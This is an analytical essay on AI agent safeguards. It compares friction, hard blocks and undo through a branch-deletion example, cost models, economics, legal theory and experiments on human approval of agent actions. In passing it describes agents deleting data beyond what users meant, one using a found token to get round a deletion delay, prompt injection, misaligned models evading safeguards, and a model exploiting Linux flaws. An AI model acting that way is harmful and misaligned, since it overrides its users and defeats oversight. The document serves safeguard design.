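# When AI safeguards should add friction rather than make actions impossible

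## What counts as friction and what counts as a block

An AI safeguard is a mechanism that stands between a request and its effect and makes a harmful effect less likely. The most familiar safeguard in a chatbot is refusal. AI agents are language models connected to tools that let them run commands, edit files and send messages. They need more kinds of safeguards because an agent's mistake can change something before anyone sees it. Friction is any safeguard that leaves an action possible but makes it slower, harder or more deliberate. A hard block is a safeguard that the person or agent facing it cannot override at the point where they encounter it.

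The word friction comes from interface design. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) links it to "microboundaries", small obstacles that interrupt automatic behaviour and leave a moment for reflection. For safeguards, the term must also cover measures that slow people down without making them reflect, such as a cap of ten requests an hour. *Frictive Policy Optimization for LLMs* (2026) goes further and counts refusal as friction, alongside clarifying questions and challenges to a false premise. That grouping is too loose for comparing designs, because a user can get past a question by answering it but a refusal offers nothing to answer. A better test is what the person or agent must do to continue.

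### One request under each design

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account of its coding agent, includes a case adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a named line of work in Git, the version-control system most software projects use, with copies on each programmer's machine and on a server the team shares. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Suppose the pattern matches forty branches, of which thirty-seven are no longer used and three hold a colleague's unfinished work.

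A warning is a message about risk that requires no decision. For example, the terminal shows a line saying that a command will delete forty branches on the shared server, and then the command runs and deletes them. The warning still has some value if the user happens to see it, because they can tell an affected colleague sooner. The software can also send the warning to the agent as text that the model reads before its next step. The agent may then cancel the deletion, but it doesn't have to.

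A confirmation, called a permission prompt in agents, holds the command until a person approves it. The result depends heavily on what the prompt shows. If it shows only the command and its pattern, the user can't learn about the three live branches from it. If it lists forty names with the last author and date of each, the user can find them, provided they read down the list. Someone who has answered thirty such prompts since lunch may not, because of a decline in attention known as approval fatigue. And if the user has gone home, nothing happens until morning, so a confirmation can be as disruptive as a block when the user is away.

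A delay is a fixed wait between a request and its effect, during which someone can cancel. With a one-day delay, the server queues the forty deletions and sends the team a notice. Nobody has to approve anything. The colleague, who would never have seen the user's permission prompt, has a day to save three branches. If nobody reads the notice, the server deletes all forty a day late. Waiting a day to delete dead branches does almost no harm, but waiting a day for an urgent security fix could do a great deal.

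A throttle limits how fast or how often something can happen. With a limit of five deletions an hour, removing forty branches takes eight hours, and a colleague who notices that the first one is gone can save the others. A throttle is close to useless against a single irreversible act, since it does not slow the first deletion.

A hard block stops the deletion, and neither the agent nor the user can override it. It protects the three live branches, but it also keeps the thirty-seven dead ones until someone with more authority removes them or changes the rule.

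In an automated check, a second model judges each proposed action and lets it run, stops it or passes it to a person. Claude Code's auto mode is such a check, and according to Anthropic it would stop this deletion because the request was vague and the action destructive.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) replaces the choice between yes and no with six responses: pause, escalate to a higher authority, narrow the agent's powers, modify the action, defer it until some condition holds, and roll back. Pausing, escalating and deferring are variants of confirmation and delay. Narrowing blocks some actions and leaves others unobstructed. An agent that may delete branches only on the user's own machine can do so freely there but is blocked from deleting them on the server, which in this case is probably what the user wanted. The same architecture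 marks a commit point, the moment when a tool call crosses the system's boundary. A safeguard can prevent the action until that point, but afterward the system can only compensate for its effects.

### Undo as repair after the event

Undo does not slow or block the agent. All forty branches are deleted at once, and the safeguard works only if they can be restored. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever made the change must be able to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change in the meantime.

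Some deleted branches meet these conditions better than others. A pull request is a proposal to merge a branch into the main code. The hosting service GitHub announced in *Restore Tidied Pull Requests* that users can restore the branch behind any closed pull request. The feature doesn't cover a half-finished branch that never had a pull request, so someone has to find that branch's last state in a local copy and upload it again.

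Undoing an agent's action can also destroy work done after it. Waghmare and Sufi ran undo procedures on small test files and repositories. In both test cases where a colleague had committed work after the agent, the usual command for reversing the latest commit removed the colleague's commit and left the agent's in place. Restoring a file from a snapshot erased later edits in all eight cases that had any. A guard that first checked for later changes preserved them by leaving the file alone. The tests were small and built to probe particular claims about recovery, so they show that undo can destroy work, but not how often it does.

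Waghmare and Sufi also grade actions in five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable (a further step reaches an acceptable state at a known cost), hard to recover, and irreversible. Their draft registry covers 536 agent tools. Of the 203 that change something, it labels 115 irreversible. These labels are uncertain. When one of the two researchers rated 148 tools with the help of AI suggestions, the ratings matched the registry on 75, and nearly all the others put the tool in a less reversible class. Working undo mechanisms are also scarce. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in 27 of 435 works, and mechanisms that reverse effects in the outside world were even rarer.

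### Four layers, and where a block stops binding

Each design can sit at any of four layers. The first is the model's answer. The second is the agent's permission system, the software that determines whether a proposed tool call runs. The third is the sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits which files, networks and tools the agent can reach. The fourth and lowest is the hardware, which includes the chips, their built-in software and the links between them. The table gives an example of each design at each layer, though some of the hardware examples are proposals rather than products.

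| Design | Model's answer | Permission system | Sandbox | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | A note on risk within the answer | A notice that a command is destructive | An alert about an unfamiliar network address | An alert about an unusual workload |
| Confirmation | A question to the user before the answer | A permission prompt | A request to open a new address | An operator's sign-off on a large job |
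| Delay | A pause before the answer appears | A queue with a cancel button | A holding area for changes | A waiting period before a large job |
| Throttle | A cap on messages per hour | A cap on commands per minute | A cap on network traffic | A cap on the speed of links between chips |
| Hard block | A refusal | A deny rule | No route to the network | A chip that needs a valid licence to run |
| Undo | Little: the user has read the text | Reversal of a file edit | Disposal of the whole environment | None: the computation is over |

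The middle two columns are easy to confuse. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a manual page for Claude Code, explains that permissions determine whether the agent asks before an action, while the sandbox determines what the action can reach once it runs. The page also describes blocks of different strength within one layer. A deny rule holds in every mode, including the one that skips nearly all prompts. Telling the agent "don't push" is weaker. The automated check treats that instruction as a reason to block, but it relies on rereading the conversation each time, and the instruction can be lost when the software condenses a long session.

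Even the deny rule binds only the agent, so the user can still open another window and delete the branches by hand. A rule on the server also covers those other routes. With the setting that GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* calls "Restrict deletions", only people with bypass permissions can delete the branches it covers, whichever program sends the request. Outside its own layer, a hard block usually only adds friction, because another route exists, though that route may take so much time, skill or authority that nobody uses it. "Impossible" is therefore a claim about one actor at one layer, and it needs checking against the other routes. A chatbot's refusal is also friction in this sense, since the user can take the question to another chatbot.

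Friction also works only on the routes it covers. Railway, a cloud hosting company, gave customers 48 hours to reverse the deletion of a storage volume, but only if they deleted it through the dashboard. A customer's coding agent found an access token on the customer's machine and sent the deletion through Railway's programming interface, where it took effect at once. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* identified the customer as PocketOS, which makes software that car rental businesses rely on. Abdelwahab reports in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company recovered the data and extended the 48-hour window to the programming interface. A one-day delay on branch deletions would fail in the same way if it were enforced in the agent's software rather than on the server.

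### What products and proposals use

Users cannot always tell from a product's label which design is in force. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set their own permissions for agents. They also manually examined five commercial agents: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in chat and agent modes. If an agent had permissions to set, they granted one, gave the agent a task that needed it, repeated the task under each available setting, and then revoked the permission.

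The Claude chatbot let users set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", which are nominally no safeguard, a confirmation and a hard block. Under "Needs approval", however, Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the request as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026. They conclude that an automated check sometimes replaced the user's decision, and the user could turn the check off only by giving up the tool. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that fell under a permission. Its agent mode, which operates a browser on a remote machine, had no permission settings and opened Gmail freely. In Claude Cowork, a user who had let the agent delete files in a folder found no way within the app to revoke that permission.

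Of the 21 proposals, twelve reduce the effort users must make, twelve enforce their rules without relying on a model's judgement, and eleven express the rules in a formal language, but none does all three. Only three depend on confirmations while the agent works, and only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Michael and Roesner studied closed products from two companies over a few weeks and observed no ordinary users, so their survey is good evidence of which designs exist but provides little evidence of how people behave under them.

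Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, counted the safeguard designs used in 21 agent systems in production as of April 2026. Sixteen let users limit what the agent can reach, fifteen used confirmations and fourteen accepted written policies. By their count, none relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent, which they took as evidence that human participation is more fundamental than automation. That count is already out of date, because Anthropic now lists auto mode as the starting mode for Claude Code on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

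### Four sources of danger

The same deletion command can have four different origins. A careless user may type "all branches" and mean "all of mine". A hostile user, such as a departing employee, may want to destroy a colleague's work. The agent may exceed what the user authorised or make an honest mistake about whose branches they are. Or, in an attack called prompt injection, an attacker may have planted an instruction in a file the agent reads, so that the agent now acts for the attacker.

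Much of the choice between designs depends on whether the risk comes from an agent's mistake, a hostile user, or prompt injection. A confirmation prompt helps when the agent makes a mistake, because the person answering wants the right outcome. A hostile user will simply approve the action. Under prompt injection, the user still wants the right outcome, but the agent's explanation of why a deletion is necessary may come from the attacker. Delays also affect agents and people differently. Waiting can cool a person's impulse, but an agent doesn't get impatient, so the value of a day's delay depends on what a person does during that time.

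Anthropic lists overeager behaviour and honest mistakes as separate causes, and adds a third, a misaligned model that pursues its own goal. Such a model belongs with agents that overstep, but it may also look for a way round the safeguard. The proposals that Michael and Roesner surveyed focus heavily on well-meaning agents that make mistakes or fall victim to prompt injection. Ten assume such an agent, six treat third-party tools as an adversary, and six state no threat. Only one deals with malicious users, so a design that does well in that literature has passed few tests against people who want to cause harm.

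### Four measures

The circumvention rate is the share of stopped attempts in which the person or agent gets the blocked result anyway, by disabling or evading the safeguard. If a rule stops 100 branch deletions in a month and 12 of those branches get deleted anyway, the rate is 12 per cent. Disabling confirmation prompts counts as circumvention, but clicking "yes" on one does not, because that is how a confirmation works. Using an exception granted by an administrator does not count either. Whether the rate is measured per attempt or over many attempts matters as much as the number, because a safeguard that fails on 1 per cent of independent attempts has about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of failing at least once in 100 attempts.

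Displacement happens when a stopped activity moves to another tool, place, time or method, and the displacement share is the fraction of the stopped activity that moves. Measuring this share requires data from outside the safeguard's own log, because the displaced activity happens elsewhere. Whether risk fell also depends on how harmful the activity is in its new place. If a fraction *d* of the stopped activity moves, and each action does *r* times as much harm there, the safeguard removes a fraction 1 − *dr* of the original harm. For example, if half the activity moves to a tool where each action does twice as much harm, total harm stays the same. Displacement can also help, as when the user takes over the branch deletion and checks the list of names first.

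Researchers measure stated trust with rating scales. Trust can also show in behaviour, such as whether people keep using the system, read its prompts, grant standing permissions or turn the safeguard off. Stated trust and behaviour don't always match. A user who clicks "always allow" may trust the agent or may be tired of the prompts, and researchers can't tell which from the click alone.

The last measure is how often the safeguard makes errors. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate actions that it stops, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful actions that it lets through. The catch rate is one minus the false negative rate. On the forty branches, a hard block stops all three harmful deletions but also all thirty-seven legitimate ones. A warning that everybody ignores stops no deletions, so its catch rate and false positive rate are both zero.

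Because harmful actions are rare, even a low false positive rate can produce many false alarms. If 20 of 10,000 actions are harmful, a check with a 90 per cent catch rate and a 1 per cent false positive rate stops 18 harmful actions and about 100 legitimate ones, so roughly 85 per cent of its stops are mistakes. The total harm from errors depends on how many there are of each kind and how much harm each one does. A needless confirmation may take a few seconds, while a needless block may end the task. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that the field can tell when agents pause too much but has no systematic way to tell when they go ahead without sufficient grounds. A user whose command fails notices at once, but a colleague whose branch was deleted may not look for it for weeks.

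## When slowing an action costs less than blocking it, in theory

Weighting each kind of error by its cost gives an expected cost per action, which puts allowing, asking and blocking on one scale.

### The expected cost of one action

Let p be the chance that a proposed action is harmful, H the size of the harm and B the value of a legitimate action. Asking a person costs c in time and attention. The reviewer stops a share d of the harmful actions (the catch rate) and wrongly stops a share f of the legitimate ones. The expected cost per action is then:

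- Allowing: pH
- Asking: c + p(1 − d)H + (1 − p)fB
- Blocking: (1 − p)B

Allowing every action leads only to harm from the bad ones, while blocking every action loses only the legitimate work, provided that nobody gets round the block. Asking a reviewer adds a small burden to every action, and it still lets through the harm the reviewer misses and loses the legitimate work the reviewer refuses.

Suppose one action in a hundred is harmful, and measure all losses in minutes of work. A harmful action takes 1,000 minutes to put right, about two working days. A legitimate one is worth 5 minutes. Answering a prompt takes six seconds (c = 0.1), and the reviewer refuses 3 per cent of legitimate actions. Allowing every action loses an average of 10 minutes per action, and blocking every action loses 4.95.

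The loss from asking depends almost entirely on the reviewer. It is 8.89 minutes with a catch rate of 13.6 per cent and 4.25 minutes with a catch rate of 60 per cent. Both rates come from experiments on people who reviewed agents' actions. Asking is better than blocking only when the catch rate is above about 53 per cent. A confirmation prompt that people answer badly is much worse than a block here, though still slightly better than having no safeguard.

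If the harm is only 100 minutes, allowing the action immediately has an expected loss of 1.00 minute, compared with 1.11 for asking the poor reviewer, so that prompt does more harm than it prevents. Asking the better reviewer is still worthwhile, with an expected loss of 0.65. The expected loss from blocking is still 4.95 because the value of the lost work hasn't changed.

Asking therefore has the lowest expected loss only for a middle band of harms, which runs from about 41 to 1,175 minutes with the better reviewer and from about 183 to 544 with the poor one. Allowing the action is better below the band, and blocking it is better above. The band exists only if d exceeds f by more than c/((1 − p)B), which is 2 percentage points in this example. A reviewer who refuses harmful and legitimate actions at nearly the same rate is doing little better than guessing, so asking one is not the best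 choice at any level of harm.

Several models of agents and robots show the same pattern. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), an agent can verify a stored fact, at a cost, before relying on it. Verification is worthwhile only at intermediate stakes, because when the stakes are high enough, no answer from an imperfect verifier would make the agent willing to act. *CATWAY* (2026) sets costs for a robot that can execute a command, ask about it or refuse it. Under those costs, if a command is either clear or unsafe, the robot should execute it without asking only when the chance that it is unsafe is below 1 in 19.

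### Which assumptions drive the result

The models differ most in their assumptions about how reliable the answer to an agent's question is. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026) adapts a classic rule for classifiers that may decline to answer. An agent should act without asking only if its confidence exceeds 1 − κ/(G + C), where κ is the effort of a question, G the gain from acting correctly and C the loss from acting wrongly. With the figures in minutes used above, the agent should ask whenever the chance of harm is above 0.01 per cent. This rule assumes that asking removes all doubt. If the reviewer catches only 60 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly refuses 3 per cent of legitimate ones, the threshold rises to 0.04 per cent. With the poor reviewer, it rises to 0.18 per cent.

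The burden of each question also matters. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) models a robot that must diagnose its own failure before attempting a repair. When a question carries a penalty of 1 unit, the robot should ask unless its diagnoses are right at least 82 per cent of the time. This threshold falls to 59 per cent at 3 units and 24 per cent at 6, and at 10 the robot should never ask. In the branch example, blocking is preferable to prompting the better reviewer once each prompt takes more than about 48 seconds.

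Six seconds is an optimistic estimate for reading forty branch names, and it leaves out the wait for someone to answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) counts that wait against asking, and says an agent should first search for the answer itself and submit the question only after a set number of failed searches. Slower reading can still be worthwhile when the harm is large. If the harm is 1,000 minutes, each extra percentage point of catch rate justifies six seconds of a reviewer's time on every prompt, compared with about half a second if the harm is 100 minutes.

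Asking a person to confirm their answer can also improve accuracy. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) includes a model in which a person answers wrongly 10 per cent of the time and each round of questions reduces the value of the outcome by 1 per cent. Its formula gives a value of 0.89 for a single question, 0.96 if the agent asks for confirmation once, and just under 0.96 if it asks for confirmation again, so one confirmation is best. The model treats each answer as an independent judgement. Approval fatigue undermines that assumption, because someone who has stopped reading will click "yes" again without reconsidering.

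Blocking does well in the example because the legitimate actions are worth little. If their value doubled to 10 minutes, blocking would lose 9.90 minutes, more than asking even the poor reviewer (9.04). Blocking also does well because the example assumes it stops every harmful action. If a tenth of them got through, with legitimate actions at their original value, blocking would lose 5.95 minutes, and asking a reviewer who catches at least 43 per cent of harmful actions would lose less.

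The most questionable assumption is that one design must cover every action. Suppose a simple rule can flag a tenth of all actions, and that tenth includes eight of every ten harmful ones. The operator blocks the flagged actions and asks the better reviewer about the rest. The average loss falls to 1.48 minutes per action, compared with 4.25 when the operator asks about everything. Even with the poor reviewer, it is 2.41. In this example, roughly sorting actions before review reduces the average loss more than a fourfold improvement in the reviewer does.

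### When the stopped harm happens elsewhere

Blocking loses some of its advantage if the people it stops go elsewhere. If a share s of the prevented harm happens elsewhere instead, blocking costs an extra spH and asking costs an extra spdH, because asking displaces only the harm the reviewer catches. With s at 50 per cent and the harm back at 1,000 minutes, blocking costs 9.95 minutes, hardly less than doing nothing. Asking now costs less than blocking even with the poor reviewer, and the catch rate above which asking costs less falls from 53 per cent to 6 per cent.

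That conclusion assumes that harm moves to other routes but legitimate work doesn't. Honest users also find other routes. For example, a programmer whose agent isn't allowed to delete a branch can delete it by hand. If half the blocked work gets done elsewhere at no extra cost, the cost of blocking is 7.48, which is again lower than the cost of using the poor reviewer.

| Case (minutes per action) | Allow | Ask, d = 13.6% | Ask, d = 60% | Block |
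|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of 1,000 | 10.00 | 8.89 | 4.25 | 4.95 |
| Harm of 100 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.65 | 4.95 |
| Harm of 1,000, half of stopped harm recurs | 10.00 | 9.57 | 7.25 | 9.95 |
| The same, and half of stopped work gets done elsewhere | 10.00 | 9.49 | 7.17 | 7.48 |

The table also uses the same displacement share for both designs. In practice, a flat refusal may send more people looking for another route than a question does, which would favour asking. Studies of restrictions on chips and model access have tried to measure how much harm moves elsewhere.

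### Friction as a price

In the calculation so far, a safeguard helps only by letting a reviewer catch mistakes. Friction can also deter the person who wants the action by making it not worth the trouble. Economists have long studied a similar choice in pollution control, where a government can tax emissions or cap them. Friction resembles the tax, and a hard block resembles a cap of zero.

Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, showed that with full information the two instruments give the same result, since for every cap there is a tax that leads to the same emissions. They come apart when the regulator doesn't know what restraint costs the people it regulates. Let σ² be the variance of the regulator's error about the marginal cost of restraint, k the steepness with which that cost rises, and b the steepness with which the benefit of further restraint falls. The advantage of a price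 over a quantity is then approximately

σ²(k − b) / (2k²)

With σ² = 4 and k = 2, the price does better by 0.5 if b is 1, and the quantity does better by 2 if b is 6. A price fixes what people pay and lets the amount vary, which does little damage when each further action does about as much harm as the one before, as with sending marketing emails. A quantity is better when harm jumps at some point, since a regulator who misjudges the price may let the amount pass that point. Weitzman mentions the level of pollution at which a river becomes unfit for swimming. Deleting backups is similar, because an agent does no harm until it deletes the last copy.

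A price is also useful when many people want to take an action for unrelated reasons, because it lets those with the strongest reasons go ahead and discourages the rest without the regulator having to know who they are. This is an argument for friction in a general-purpose chatbot, whose operator can't know how much each question matters to the person asking.

However, the argument fails when the people who most want to take the action would also do the most harm with it. Weitzman notes in a footnote that when the cost of restraint and its benefit rise together, the advantage shifts toward quantity limits. A departing employee who wants to wipe a colleague's work will tolerate far more inconvenience than one who is tidying up.

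The analogy also fits neither blocking nor friction exactly. Weitzman compares the best price with the best quantity, and zero is seldom the best quantity, so a throttle is closer than a block to the cap in his model. A tax raises money that someone can spend, while the time people lose to friction benefits nobody. The choice between price and quantity matters in the model because the regulator must commit to one before learning the true costs. A software company can change a rule the same afternoon, so a wrong first choice is easier to correct than in pollution control.

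Displacement between companies or countries complicates this further. In *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, Weitzman (2019) found that when pollution crosses borders and the uncertainties are independent, each jurisdiction's best strategy is still to apply the original rule to its own costs and benefits. The strategy that is best for each jurisdiction individually may not be best for all of them together.

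### Ordeals, and whom they put off

Wasted time can do some good if it deters the right people. In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) studied welfare programmes whose administrators can't tell the needy from impostors. They called a pure burden on applicants an ordeal. If a benefit is worth 100 units to one applicant and 10 to another, an ordeal that imposes a burden of 11 units makes the second give up, while the first still gains 89. In *Strategic Sorting*, Zeckhauser later applied the idea to health care, where waiting time is the most common ordeal.

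The burden can leave the people who bear it better off. In Nichols and Zeckhauser's main example, a government gives money to a low earner and must keep a high earner from posing as one. Capping the recipient's earnings at 3.6, when they would otherwise earn 4.375, makes posing unattractive enough that the government can raise the payment from 1.25 to 1.575, and the recipient gains overall. An AI company could similarly require a tedious application for access to a riskier tool. If the tedium keeps misusers away, the company can give approved applicants more freedom than it would risk giving everyone.

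Ordeals work this way only if they burden impostors substantially more than intended recipients, or if impostors value access less. An ordeal screens people by how much they want access, but a safeguard usually needs to screen them by why they want it. If a saboteur values access at 100 units and a curious student values it at 10, an ordeal with a burden of 11 units for each stops the student and admits the saboteur.

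Friction is therefore best suited to stopping careless and half-hearted misuse. Security specialists call this target hardening: making an attack difficult enough that many attackers give up, without making it impossible. Redmiles (2024), in *Friction Matters*, presents hardening as something to balance against the pursuit of perfect protection. The calculation above suggests that hardening removes most of the expected harm with little burden when most of that harm comes from people with weak motives, but mainly burdens everyone else when it comes from a few determined people.

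### Harm that nobody can undo

Irreversibility first affects the formula through H. If a deleted branch can't be recovered, H may be 1,000 minutes. If a backup restores it in 20 minutes, allowing the deletion loses an average of 0.20 minutes per action. Asking takes at least 0.25 minutes per action, even with a reviewer who catches everything, so in that case no confirmation prompt is worth having. A reliable undo can therefore help users more than a better prompt, but the small tests by Waghmare and Sufi showed that an undo can itself destroy later work.

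The other effect concerns timing. Baldursson and colleagues (2004) cite economic research in which irreversibility changes how people decide. Its central idea is that someone who can wait and learn shouldn't judge an irreversible step only by its expected value today, because taking it gives up the chance to decide later with better information.

Suppose an operator thinks a new agent is equally likely to take harmful actions 0.1 per cent or 1.9 per cent of the time, which averages to the same 1 per cent as before. Leaving aside the option of asking, an operator who had to choose permanently would block, for an expected loss of 4.95 minutes per action. If a trial would reveal the true rate, the operator could allow the agent's actions at the lower rate and keep blocking them at the higher one, for an expected loss of 2.95 minutes. Blocking the first 100 of 1,000 actions during the trial,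 and then choosing correctly, gives an expected loss of 3.15 minutes per action overall.

This argument favors blocking first and relaxing the block later, because the operator can lift a block but can't undo harm. It doesn't justify a permanent block, and it holds only if the operator learns more in the meantime. An agent that is switched off generates no evidence about its own safety, so somebody has to test it where its actions do no damage, such as in a sandbox. Likewise, a one-day delay helps only if somebody reviews the queued actions.

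### Effort means little to an agent

Prices and ordeals both work only if whoever faces the friction would rather avoid it, as people generally would. Suppose each attempt to get past a safeguard has a 1 per cent chance of success and takes a person five minutes. Success would take 100 attempts on average, or more than eight hours of dull work, and most people would give up. For an AI agent that spends a cent on each attempt, success would cost about a dollar on average.

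In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, published in April 2026, Anthropic says that computer security defences which rely mainly on friction "may become considerably weaker" against attackers who use language models, while hard barriers remain important. Friction makes an attack "tedious, rather than impossible", and models run at large scale get through tedious steps quickly.

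The evidence for this is a set of case studies by Anthropic of its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, not a measured comparison of the two kinds of defence. In one exercise, the model selected 40 known flaws in the Linux operating system and tried to use each to gain greater control of the machine. More than half of the attempts succeeded. But several thousand scans for flaws it could exploit remotely produced no working attack, which Anthropic attributes to Linux's layered defences.

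The cases also blur the line between friction and barriers. Anthropic names two hard barriers, one of which hides where the core of the operating system sits in memory. In some of the successful attacks, the model got past it by using a separate flaw. This kind of barrier works only while its secret is kept, so it too can be hard to break at one layer and passable from another. It still differs from mere tedium because patience alone doesn't get an attacker through.

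AI also weakens ordeals aimed at people, because people can have a machine complete them. Research reported in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that screening of job applicants became 4 to 9 per cent less accurate when the applicants had access to ChatGPT. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes work that follows explicit rules, such as summarising existing case law, from work that needs expertise or creativity. AI readily replaces effort on the first kind, so that effort no longer separates able candidates from weak ones. Similarly, a form that requires 500 words on why someone needs access to a dangerous tool now burdens mainly people who write the answer themselves.

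Friction that doesn't depend on effort works better. If it covers all the attacker's accounts, a limit of ten attempts a day spreads those 100 attempts over ten days, whether an agent or a person makes them, and gives the operator that long to notice the failures. A fee works on anyone with a limited budget, and a requirement to appear in person is hard to delegate to software.

A confirmation prompt is a special case because it burdens the user who answers it, not the agent that wants to act. Thirty prompts in an afternoon tire the user but leave the agent just as willing to propose another action. The prompt is therefore neither a price in Weitzman's sense nor an ordeal in Nichols and Zeckhauser's. Because it doesn't deter the agent, its only value is in the share of bad actions the user catches, and repeated prompts may lower that share.

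### Whether to make wrongdoing impossible

The formula counts every prevented wrong as a gain. Legal scholars have questioned that, at least where the safeguard constrains people. Rich (2013), in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, examined "impossibility structures", government mandates that make a crime practically impossible for everyone. The main example is a sensor in every new car that keeps the engine from starting if the driver has drunk too much. Danny Rosenthal had argued earlier that such measures are only a more effective version of familiar controls that make crime harder. Rich disagrees, because ordinary law tells people they shouldn't commit a crime, while an impossibility structure makes them unable to. A steering lock is meant to convince a thief that the car isn't worth stealing, so it still addresses a choice. The alcohol sensor blocks the act without trying to change the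 driver's reasoning.

Making a crime impossible has several advantages. It protects the victim, spares the would-be offender a conviction and saves the public the cost of a trial. Rich adds that it treats everyone alike, whereas police and prosecutors choose whom to pursue and may do so with prejudice. Friction also affects people unequally, because a delay or a long form is easier to bear for people with time, money and experience of dealing with institutions.

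But blocking an action also prevents justified exceptions. People sometimes break a rule for good reason, as when a driver speeds to hospital with an injured passenger or a captain enters a forbidden port in a storm. Courts can excuse them afterward, but only if they were able to act in the first place. Such cases raise B in the cost formula. If one legitimate action in a thousand is an emergency worth 5,000 minutes and the rest are worth 5, the average doubles to about 10, which makes blocking cost more than asking even the poor reviewer.

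An emergency override would allow exceptions again, but Rich doubts that it would work for drunk drivers, because their judgement is impaired when they must decide whether to use it. A sensor without an override might also lead people who expect to be needed as drivers to stay sober. The objection about impaired judgement is weaker for a coding agent, because a person with unimpaired judgement, rather than the agent itself, can decide whether to allow an exception.

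Making an action impossible also makes a bad rule harder to contest. The United States Supreme Court struck down Virginia's ban on interracial marriage because Mildred and Richard Loving had broken it and challenged their convictions. If the marriage had been impossible, there would have been no conviction to challenge. Preventive measures also work out of sight, so people may not know that a rule has removed an option or whom to complain to. Christina Mulligan had advised separating objections to a rule from objections to the technology that enforces it. Rich thinks the two belong together, since people tolerate some laws only because they expect patchy enforcement. The article's practical remedy is to record each decision and give people a real chance to challenge it. Unlike a silent refusal, a chatbot refusal that gives a reason and a way to appeal meets some of this objection.

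The third loss is responsibility. Punishment teaches people that an act is wrong, and Rich notes the irony that the better a crime is prevented, the less of this teaching happens. Edward Cheng, whose earlier work is more favourable to structural controls, also conceded that they may relieve people of the duty to police themselves. Someone who has had several drinks can get into the car and rely on the sensor to stop them if they are too drunk to drive, so a failed attempt no longer proves bad intent. Users who rely on a block may similarly stop checking what their agent proposes, which is dangerous wherever the block misses harmful actions.

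A confirmation keeps a person responsible, at least formally. In the framework of *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), an agent's permissions change only after a verified act of consent or revocation, however confident the agent is about what the user wants. A "yes" therefore gives the agent permission as well as information, and the cost formula doesn't account for the permission. But holding someone responsible for three lost branches is fair only if the prompt showed them the branch names.

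These objections apply to some blocks more than others. Rich's definition covers government mandates but not private precautions such as a door lock, so it would include a law requiring limits in every AI chip but exclude one company's deny rule. A rule that binds only a coding agent also takes little freedom from its user. The moral case for friction is much stronger where the safeguard constrains what a person can learn, say or do and leaves them no other route.

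The case for slowing an action rather than blocking it is strongest when the rule depends on intent. A sensor can measure blood alcohol, and a server can recognise a protected branch. But most offences depend on intent, and a device that tries to prevent them must either guess it or stop innocent people too. According to Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times*, Rich would accept perfect prevention for offences that don't depend on the offender's state of mind, but sees it as a threat to freedom of thought for most others. A chatbot asked about poisons would have to judge intent, because a novelist, a worried parent and a poisoner can all type the same words.

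## Experiments on people who approve or deny an agent's actions

In experiments published in 2026, people reviewing an agent's work had catch rates from about 14 to 76 per cent. The lowest rate comes from the largest experiment.

### One dangerous command in a long session

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic tested whether people would approve a clearly dangerous command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

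The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. The automated check in auto mode stopped 937 of them, or 89 per cent, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped 6 that the check let through. By subtraction, both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110.

Having a tester review the commands that the check let through would have added little, raising the total caught from 937 to 943, or from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. If people and the check made unrelated mistakes, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check missed. They caught 6, so those commands were probably harder for people to catch too.

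Testers stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This is the most direct measurement so far of approval fatigue in people supervising agents. However, Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point in the session. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start, which would explain some of the drop. Fatigue also can't be the whole problem, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

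The testers also had nothing at stake. The code wasn't theirs, and they could reasonably assume that the environment was disposable, which would make people less careful. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than they would at work. Nobody knows which effect was larger, so 13.6 per cent is not an estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands on their own machines. This kind of test is better suited to comparisons within it, such as between early and late prompts. The comparison with the check is less reliable than it looks, because higher stakes might make a person more careful but would not change the check's verdict.

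Anthropic was testing its own product. For this experiment, it reports no false positive rate for the testers or the check, and a check that refused every command would have scored 100 per cent.

### Rules written in advance

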